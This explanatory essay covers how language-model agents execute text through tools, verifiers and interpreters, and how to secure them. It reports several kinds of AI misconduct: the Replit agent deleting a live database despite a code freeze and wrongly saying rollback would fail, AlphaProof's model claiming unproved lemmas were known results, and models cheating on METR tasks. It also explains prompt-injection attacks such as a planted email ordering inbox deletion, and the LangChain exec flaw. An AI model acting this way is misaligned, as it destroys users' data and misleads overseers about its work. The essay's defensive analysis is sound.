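Researchers built the basic loop in 2022. In ReAct, Yao and co-authors prompted a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia, and added the results to the prompt. In program-aided prompting, Gao and co-authors had a model write Python programs to solve maths problems, and a Python runtime ran them to calculate the answers.

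In 2023, Schick and co-authors at Meta trained a model called Toolformer to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into its text. They kept a call in the training data only if its result made the following tokens easier to predict. That year, OpenAI also gave ChatGPT subscribers a code interpreter that ran the model's Python programs on the company's servers.

Open Interpreter ran such code on the user's own computer. Its safety notes from the GPT-4 period advised running it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can affect. They also recommended GPT-4, saying it "truly understands" that someone could run the code it writes. A command that deletes a disk has the same effect whether or not the model understood it, though a belief that the model understands might affect which one a user chooses.

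In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to describe tools to applications, so a developer can write a connection once and use it with many models. Companies also train their models on particular tools. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used its formats for shell commands and file editing, and reports that Claude uses these formats more reliably than custom ones that do the same job.

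### What gives a tool call its meaning

An agent's input mixes chains of thought, tool calls and the results of those calls. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that only the chains of thought need not mean anything outside the model. They also describe tool calls as commitments to the outside world, some of them irreversible.

McDermott's test for wishful names shows that a tool call's meaning depends on what the interpreter does in response. Suppose a developer renames `get_current_weather` to `G0034` in both the function list and the dispatcher. A call to `G0034` then fetches the weather. If the developer instead keeps the old name but connects it to code that deletes a file, the string printed earlier deletes a file. The English words may still affect which function the model chooses.

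The chain of thought before the call has no such fixed meaning. The dispatcher receives only the call, so it would have fetched the same forecast if the model had written dots instead of a chain of thought. In the "Baby Shark" example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a dispatcher would have set the volume with or without the reason the model invented.

A dispatcher doesn't add the coherence that, according to Bender and colleagues, human readers add to a model's text. If the model names the wrong city, the dispatcher requests the weather for the wrong city. A tool call therefore has a definite but narrow meaning. It may not match what the user wanted, and it doesn't show that the model understands what weather is.

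The string also doesn't show what led the model to write it. The model may have inferred that the question needed current data, reproduced a pattern from training on similar requests, or followed an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page in its input. The interpreter receives the same characters in each case and handles them the same way. Telling these cases apart requires examining the model's input or its internal activity.

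### How often a person approves the action

Generated text can also lead to action when a person follows a model's advice. If a chatbot suggests a command to free up disk space, the user has to copy it into a terminal, and may first notice that it would delete the family photos. No parser is involved, and the text takes effect only if the person judges it good advice. When an agent asks for approval before each action, a person makes a similar judgement before the interpreter runs the text.

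In early 2026, Claude Code asked for this approval by default, but many users turned it off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for new users, which suggests that some had switched from approving each step to watching the work and intervening. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for over 45 minutes.

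The same study sampled nearly a million tool calls from agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude classified the calls and labeled 73% as having some human involvement. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to take irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Some of these may have been simulations, which the researchers could not tell apart from real actions.

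In August 2026, Anthropic stopped making step-by-step approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. In the new default, called auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it identifies as destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

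Anthropic justified the change partly by arguing that approval had become a habit. Users accepted 97% of permission prompts, though this isn't strong evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. In a more direct test of attention, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

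The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The low refusal rate is therefore good evidence that frequent approval prompts provide weak protection, even if the exact figure would differ in ordinary work.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not lead to safe behaviour. He points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause harm.

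## Does running or checking the text supply reasoning that the model lacks?

A program used with a language model can do two jobs. It can act as a calculator, carrying out steps that the model might get wrong, such as the multiplication in `print(17*24)`. It can also act as a verifier, accepting or rejecting an answer that the model has already written. After a rejection, the model can try again.

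### Handing the steps to a calculator

Tools help most with tasks that take many exact steps. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on puzzles that require turning one arrangement of items into another with a fixed set of moves. The models solved 17–42% of the puzzles with a chain of thought alone and 76–94% when they could use tools. A simple search program solves such a puzzle in under a tenth of a second.

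Without tools, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 78% of the puzzles that take 10 moves and 34% of those that take 30. A constant error rate that gave 78% after 10 moves would give 47% after 30, so the model seems to become less reliable as its text grows. Guo and colleagues therefore let the error rate rise with every step:

$$P(\text{no error in } m \text{ steps}) \le \exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L}\right)$$

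Here $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start and $\gamma/L$ is the increase per step. Their figures for GPT-4o imply a starting rate of 2% and an increase of 0.1 percentage points per step, which gives an accuracy of about 77% at 10 moves, 34% at 30 and 10% at 50. They think the model's attention to the current arrangement weakens as the text grows, but the part of this effect they measured explains only about a tenth of the increase in the error rate. A Python runtime avoids the problem because it stores the arrangement exactly.

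The model still has to turn the question into a program. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) found that when a question contains distracting text, models with tools do not necessarily beat models that just write a chain of thought. This may be because the distracting text leads the model to choose the wrong numbers, which Python's exact arithmetic cannot correct.

Tools can also change what the model writes. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that tools raised final accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the written reasoning became shallower, and it was less coherent the more often a model called them. Some of this is harmless, since a person with a calculator also writes fewer lines. But suppose a model has to show that $n^2 + n$ is always even, and it checks the first thousand cases and answers yes. The answer is right, but the model hasn't explained why it holds for every $n$,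 which is that $n^2 + n = n(n + 1)$ and one of $n$ and $n + 1$ must be even.

### Writing code for Apple's puzzles

Apple's puzzle tests required models to write out every move. Two replies let models write programs instead. One is Lawsen's, with its test on 15 disks in the Tower of Hanoi. In the version titled *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote a function in the programming language Lua in under 5,000 tokens, with what the reply describes as very high accuracy. In Python, such a function can be this short:

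```
def hanoi(n, source, spare, target):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, target, spare)
        print(source, "to", target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, source, target)
```

To move $n$ disks, the function first moves the top $n - 1$ out of the way, then moves the largest disk, then puts the others back on top of it. With 15 disks, these five lines print 32,767 moves.

The reply concludes that the models' reasoning is intact once they no longer have to list every move. A sceptic can answer that this function appears in many programming courses, so a model could write it from memory. The puzzle also tested whether a model can follow a procedure for hundreds of steps without a mistake, and writing a program avoids that test. Shojaee and colleagues had already found that giving models the algorithm did not help, so not knowing the method was not the main problem.

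*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) provides a better test, because one of its puzzles was too large for a textbook search. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed every non-trivial River Crossing puzzle it was given and sometimes wrote that a solvable one was impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved puzzles with up to five pairs, usually by writing a program that tried all possible sequences of crossings, shortest first.

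With 20 pairs and a boat for four, that search takes too long, so the model has to find a plan. GPT-4o wrote a plausible but wrong plan, ran it and presented the invalid result as a solution. o4-mini's first plan was wrong too, but the model had written a simulation of the puzzle, which exposed the error. o4-mini then switched to moving the actors and agents in pairs, checked the new plan and solved the puzzle.

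Both models had Python, so the tool can't explain the difference between them. Running o4-mini's plan revealed its mistake, but the model initiated the test and produced the replacement plan. This is decent evidence of reasoning, though it comes from one puzzle that is fairly easy once someone thinks of keeping pairs together.

Khan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models fail at execution and not at reasoning. Without tools, o4-mini wrongly concluded that a solvable puzzle was impossible, but the lack of tools did not force it to draw that conclusion.

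### Sixty attempts and a verifier

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If a perfect verifier checks them, the chance of success in 60 attempts is the same as pass@60:

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

The verifier discards failed attempts but does not improve the model, which still fails 19 times in 20. Computer scientists call this method generate and test.

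Now suppose the verifier also accepts 1% of wrong answers, and the program submits the first answer that the verifier accepts. A formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that this answer is right after up to $N$ attempts:

$$S_N = \frac{p}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = p + f(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that an attempt is right, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and $s$ is the chance that it accepts an attempt. (The formula in this form assumes that it accepts every right answer.) After 60 attempts, the results are:

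| Chance per attempt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 95.4% | 0% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 1% | 81.9% | 15.6% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | None | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 19.9% | 39.6% | 40.5% |

A verifier that accepts only one wrong answer in a hundred therefore still submits a wrong answer in about one run in six on the easier problem. On the harder problem, it submits twice as many wrong answers as right ones, because the model produces many more wrong answers. More attempts don't solve this, because as $N$ grows, $S_N$ approaches $p/s$, which is 84% for the easier problem and 33% for the harder one.

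A verifier that rejects right answers does much less damage. If it rejected half of them but never accepted a wrong one, 60 attempts at the easier problem would succeed 78% of the time, and 120 attempts would bring the success rate back to 95%.

Real attempts are not independent either. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, at least one of ten attempts would be correct on 96% of them. According to Iyengar, the actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding more judges has a similar weakness. When eight language models judged answers to another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of them.

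In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that on programming benchmarks of the time, a larger share of weaker models' programs passed a short test suite but failed a longer one. If 84% of the programs a weak model gets past the short suite are correct, no number of attempts will let it match a model that is right 90% of the time on its first try. When they also counted the harm done by wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts cost nothing.

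### Checking each step in Lean

Generate and test therefore works best with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. Lean comes close for mathematical proofs. It is a language for writing theorems and proofs, with a program that checks each step against fixed rules. The program keeps a list of goals still to be proved and accepts the proof when the list is empty.

A Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers, $a$ and $b$, is even must give a whole number whose double is $a + b$. By the definition of "even", $a = 2k$ and $b = 2m$ for some whole numbers $k$ and $m$. Choosing $k + m$ as the number leaves the equation $2k + 2m = 2(k + m)$ to prove. A rule of arithmetic proves this equation, which completes the proof. If the proof used $k + m + 1$ instead, the remaining equation would be false, no rule would prove it, and Lean would report an error however convincing the argument sounded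 to a reader.

AlphaProof Nexus, a system from Google DeepMind, puts a language model in a loop with Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic version. The user supplies a file that states the theorem and has `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof should go. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file and receives Lean's error messages as input. If a `sorry` remains at the end of a session, the model adds a note about what it has learned, and a new session starts from there. A separate check confirms that the model has not changed the theorem or added an axiom that makes it trivial.

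The full version adds a specialised prover and a shared pool of unfinished proofs, which another model ranks. This version proved nine of 353 Erdős statements, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

The failed attempts show why the checker matters. The model often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved helper statement that was nearly the same as the theorem, even when told not to. In other attempts, it left a helper statement unproved and claimed that it was a known result, but the researchers found that no such result existed. Text like this looks like a proof but doesn't prove the theorem, and a tired human reader might accept it.

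### Searching for objects with AlphaEvolve

The goal of some problems is to find an object that a program can score, such as the tightest packing of eleven shapes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, mostly of this kind. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites some of the best programs found so far. An evaluator then runs each new program and scores the object it produces, and the high-scoring programs go into the next round.

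In the mode the team used most, each program is itself a search method with a time limit, such as 100 seconds, so one call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it for several. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that experts using conventional methods could probably have found some of the improvements. The system performed poorly when small changes to a program did not produce gradual changes in the score.

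The search can make up for a weaker model on some problems but not on others. On one easy problem, a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars, although it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. On a harder problem, the cheap model did not find the most elaborate constructions.

AlphaEvolve has also contributed to general proofs. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, it found a construction that works in general, another Google system proved the construction correct, and a third system translated the proof into Lean. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so a program has no object to score.

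### Is the reasoner the model or the whole system?

In Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo design, from 2024, a language model proposes a solution, such as a plan, and external verifiers check it. If they find a fault, their criticism goes into the next prompt. Kambhampati and colleagues write that any such system raises the question of who does the verifying and with what guarantees. They consider language models problematic as verifiers and prefer programs that can guarantee at least part of the result.

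Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell both told Quanta Magazine that the leading systems work partly because ordinary software guides and verifies their output. That is true of AlphaProof Nexus, but it doesn't show how much of the work the model does.

A verifier on its own contributes very little to finding a proof. A program that drew tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular 100-token proof about once in $10^{500}$ attempts. To succeed within a few hundred attempts, the generator has to narrow the possibilities almost entirely by itself.

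Experiments with AlphaProof Nexus support this. Tsoukalas and colleagues re-ran the basic loop on the nine Erdős problems that the full system had already solved. It solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. With smaller Gemini models, the same loop solved none, so Lean could not make up for a weaker model. The specialised prover also solved none on its own. Because the test included only problems the full system had solved, it provides little evidence about problems where the extra components might be essential.

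*OEIS Open* (2026) tested newer models on the same 492 conjectures about number sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar cost. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the 9% counts only proofs whose formal statements passed a manual review. Even so, the results suggest that a better model can help more than a more elaborate system.

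Sébastien Bubeck replied to the emphasis on software by saying that people don't use Lean when they reason. If OpenAI's model did prove the unit distance result without Lean, a model can produce a long valid proof without a program correcting it along the way. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence means moving the test into the generator, and they see training with verifiers as a shift of this kind. By that standard, a model that needs fewer attempts after such training has become more intelligent, even if the verifier was once an outside program.

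For the Tower of Hanoi, the model supplies the method and the runtime executes it. In AlphaProof Nexus, the model supplies the steps and Lean verifies them. The model's contribution is harder to separate from the program's in AlphaEvolve's search mode, because the model writes a search method but doesn't see most of the candidates. A user who wants a correct answer can treat the whole system as the reasoner, but someone who wants to predict how the model will behave without the verifier can't.

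### How much the surrounding software can change a score

Software around a model can affect its performance even if it neither calculates nor checks anything. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. A harness is the program that passes information from the environment to the model and the model's actions back to the environment. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

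Context management determines which parts of a long history stay in the model's input. The model works only from that input, so the harness in effect controls its memory. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The higher score shows what Astra can do when software manages its history well, and both the model and the harness contribute to it. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks an ability, because it may fail a test under one harness and pass it under another.

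### What a verifier doesn't encode

A verifier checks only what someone has written into it. Lean, for example, checks a proof against a formal statement, which may not match the original problem. Two of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved asked about the "density" of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. As one counts higher, this share approaches a fixed value for some sets but keeps rising and falling for others. The system found proofs for one reading of "density", and the problems were then reworded to specify the low end of this variation in one case and the high end in the other. The system then solved the corrected versions.

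An argument by GPT-5.2 Pro led to a Lean proof of Erdős problem 728, but the wording on the problem website was vague and it was unclear what Erdős had intended, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

Test suites for programs leave out much more. Suppose a suite checks that `multiply(17, 24)` returns 408 and `multiply(3, 5)` returns 15. A program that only stores those two answers passes, though it is just a tiny version of Block's lookup table. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, examine only the code's behavior, not how it works, and can pass incorrect code or fail correct code. Having a model write the tests doesn't solve the problem. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that such tests tend to cover the kinds of mistakes models make and miss many that people make.

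Even the tests in a prominent benchmark can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a model passes if its repair satisfies a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them (about 82, or one in six of the whole set) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so they may have solved some from memory.

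A model can also exploit a gap in the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimates 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated count as failures, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the upper figure is little evidence of how long a task the model can complete. But the wide range shows how much a measurement of ability can depend on whether the verifier accepts only the work that its designers wanted.

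## What goes wrong when generated text is executed, and what limits the damage?

An interpreter runs a wrong command just as it runs a right one, and no verifier is there to stop most of the commands an agent writes before they run. Damage can start with a plausible mistake, text an attacker planted in the model's input, or permissions the task didn't need. Some remedies don't require a better model.

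### Packages that do not exist

Programmers use packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Installing a package can immediately run code written by whoever uploaded it.

Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked the package names against the registries' lists. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were not on the lists, including 205,474 distinct made-up names. Package names follow loose conventions, so a model that writes likely tokens can easily produce a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist.

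An invented package name does little harm if the installation simply fails. But an attacker can register the name and fill the package with malicious code, which is known as slopsquatting. The attacker needs to know in advance which names models will invent, and many are predictable. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

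Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the names against the live registries. The table shows what share of the named packages did not exist:

| Study | Model | Invented packages |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.59% |
| | GPT-4 | 4.05% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 5.76% |
| | Best open-source model (DeepSeek 1B) | 13.63% |
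| | Average of open-source models | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | 4.80% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

The commercial models of early 2026 therefore invented packages about as often as those of 2024, and a leading open-weight model now matched them. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked each model which packages its code needed, whereas Churilov read the names from install commands and import statements. Churilov also tested the models without tools, so the rates may not apply to an agent that can search a registry.

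These rates are easy to overstate. In earlier versions, Churilov had counted some correct import statements as inventions, because a package and the module inside it can have different names. Fixing this and making other corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found another error in earlier methods, which counted parts of Python's standard library as missing packages and so inflated rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked his data for this error and did not find it.

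All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of the shared names differ from a real package's name by one character. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found instead that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes, but its sample had only 403 different modules, so it could easily have missed recurring names.

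Attackers don't seem to be registering invented names in large numbers. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names, or about 1%, and at least one of those packages carried malware. If 4% of the package names a model suggests are invented and 1% of those are later registered, about one suggested name in 2,500 is an invention that someone has registered. This average probably understates the risk from an attacker who picks the names that models invent most often. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

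An earlier experiment suggests that people would install such a package. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under an invented name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of these downloads may have come from automated copying of the registry rather than from people following a model's advice.

### Checking that a package exists

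Looking up a package before installing it catches ordinary mistakes, but it fails once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 package names in the output of models running on local computers. About half of them existed on PyPI and would pass such a check. The classifier flagged these because their metadata looked suspicious, so some may be legitimate packages.

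*PackMonitor* (2026) moves the check into token generation and claims "zero package hallucinations" in its title. Checking against the registry at that stage would still let through a name that an attacker had registered. Spracklen and colleagues think a curated list of trusted packages would work better, though someone has to keep it up to date and it will block good packages that are new or obscure.

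Changing the model helps only partly. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on valid answers, which cut its rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7% but also lowered its score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Adding the names of relevant real packages to the prompt, without retraining, lowered the rate only to 12.2%. Djire and colleagues tried this second method on eight small models in four programming languages, and it lowered the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations.

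### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was using the agent to build software. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change the software. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

Both instructions were text for the model to read. They could make a deletion less likely, but the agent still had permission to delete, so the database ran the command.

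According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's agent later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence about the cause, because the agent may have produced a plausible but false explanation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked how it had added two numbers.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway, and LatestLY reproduces his post saying the rollback did work. If he had trusted the agent's answer, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

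Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was separating the databases used for development from those used by customers, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit has not said how many accidents these changes prevented. Separating the databases is the most convincing change, because an agent that can't reach the customers' database can't delete it, whatever the model writes. Rollback has the best evidence in this case, since it recovered the data.

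Many databases also let a program see a command's effect before making it final. The program opens a transaction, runs the command and checks the result, then confirms or cancels the whole transaction. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove one duplicate customer, and the database reports 1,200 deleted rows. The program can cancel the transaction without losing any data, but it can catch the mistake this way only if someone has told it how many rows to expect.

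Some actions need a delay before they become permanent. A program can move deleted files to a trash folder for thirty days, or hold outgoing email for ten minutes. Backups protect against deletion only if the agent's account can't delete them too.

### Instructions hidden in data

Lemkin's agent did its damage without an attacker, but in a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. In Simon Willison's example from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), an assistant can read and manage its owner's email, and a stranger sends a message telling the assistant to delete everything in the inbox.

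To answer a request about that inbox, the model computes

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{developer's instructions, user's request, stranger's email})$$

The network receives all three parts as a single sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the user's words priority. But the markers are tokens too, and how the network responds to them depends on its training. Nothing in the formula prevents a sentence in the email from raising the probability of a tool call that deletes messages.

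The assistant can't ignore every instruction in an email, because the user may want it to follow some of them, such as a colleague's "please move our meeting to Tuesday". Whether it should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and a malicious instruction can also look like an ordinary English request.

Databases once had a similar problem. A website would paste a visitor's text into a database query, and the database ran any commands the text contained. Programmers solved this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so the database never parses the text as a command. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison argues that language models have no equivalent. He knows of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its input while safely applying them to another. Nobody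 has proved that a reliable method is impossible.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main defences that leave trusted and untrusted text in one sequence. Some developers train the model to resist instructions from outside sources. Others filter the incoming text, mark which parts are untrusted, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. These methods can make attacks succeed less often, but they generally depend on learned behaviour and offer no firm guarantee that an attack will fail.

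Willison considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

An attacker who learns from failed attempts would do better than this.

### A calculator that could run any program

The damage from a successful injection depends on what the interpreter accepts. In early 2023, LangChain, a software library for connecting language models to other programs, included a component that had the model turn mathematics questions into code, then passed the code to Python's `exec` function. Answering "What is 17 × 24?" only requires code that multiplies two numbers, but `exec` runs any Python code, including code that reads or deletes files.

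An attacker could use prompt injection to run arbitrary code through this component, according to the flaw's public record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023). The flaw affected versions up to 0.0.131. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10 in its own entry, *CVE-2023-29374* (2023).

A component meant for sums can use a much narrower interpreter. In outline:

```
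evaluate(part):
    if part is a number:        return the number
    if part is left + right:    return evaluate(left) + evaluate(right)
    (and likewise for -, * and /)
    otherwise:                  reject the text
```

This program returns 408 for `17*24`. It rejects code that opens a file, because none of its rules covers opening files. An attacker might still get the model to write `17*25`, and the user would then see 425. If the parser also limits input length, a wrong number is about the worst an attacker can achieve. As long as the parser has no bugs, this protection holds even if the attacker controls every token the model writes, because it comes from the parser's rules.

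*CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, considers prompt injection the most significant risk for agents. The calculator example shows why handling output matters as much as filtering input. A program should treat a model's output like text from an unknown visitor, and check it against the narrowest format the task allows before passing it on.

### More authority than the task needs

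Most useful agents do more than arithmetic, so their developers have to decide what else to allow. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises email needs to read messages but not to send or delete them. If it has no function for sending, a planted instruction can't make it forward the inbox to a stranger.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. But an assistant that answers email needs them all. His *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a paper proposing designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, in return for better security.

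A sandbox that confines an agent to one folder contains damage from faulty code, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing a function the sandbox permits. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

An allowlist names the commands, websites or recipients that an agent may use, and the interpreter blocks everything else. It protects well only if each entry is narrow, such as permission to email three colleagues. Permission to start Python is as broad as permission to run any shell command.

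Developers often leave the remaining decisions to a person, who approves or refuses each action. The best evidence on how well this works is Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands and became less careful as the prompts went on. Expertise doesn't fully prevent such lapses. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 because he was jet-lagged.

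Tallam and Miller suggest asking users for approval less often. In their scheme, an agent could read ordinary data after a basic check. It would need a quick confirmation to change the user's own files based on untrusted data, and stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. They didn't test the scheme with users. Fewer requests would probably reduce fatigue, but that would not be enough, because even the fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands.

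### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, uses an interpreter that accepts much more than arithmetic and much less than full Python. Willison explains the design, which builds on his own proposal from 2023. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. A model that sees only this request writes a short program, roughly:

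```
email = get_last_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow.")
```

The interpreter runs the first line and fetches the email. The second line calls a separate model, which reads the email and returns an address. This second model can't call any tools, and the interpreter accepts its output only if it has the form of an email address. The model that wrote the program never sees the email, so a sentence planted there can't make it add a fourth line that deletes the inbox.

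The planted sentence could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's earlier design had no defence against this, and he credits the DeepMind researchers with finding the flaw. CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from, including that `address` depends on `email`, which a stranger may have written. Before running `send_email`, it applies a policy that lets the message go out if the user already trusts the address and otherwise requires the user's approval.

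Like the arithmetic parser, the interpreter works through the program piece by piece and enforces its rules at each step. Ordinary Python would run the same three lines without recording who might have influenced the address.

The protection comes from separating the models, which fixes the sequence of possible actions before any model reads untrusted data, and from policies that control which data may go into each action. A user can have the separation without the policies, which affects how to interpret the test results.

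### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks while some of the data they read contains planted instructions. Willison quotes the DeepMind paper as saying CaMeL "effectively solves" this benchmark. The claim is about security, and CaMeL still fails some of the tasks. Tallam and Miller give a completion rate of 67%, but they did not run the test themselves and do not give the rate for an unprotected agent.

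Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completed only half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Bank transfers often depend on outside data, such as an account number on a bill, so the checks may reduce task completion less for other kinds of work.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this burden, and Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so if a user pastes in text from a website, the planning model reads it. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL doesn't check the agent's final answer to the user. A summary could repeat a planted instruction, and the user might follow it.

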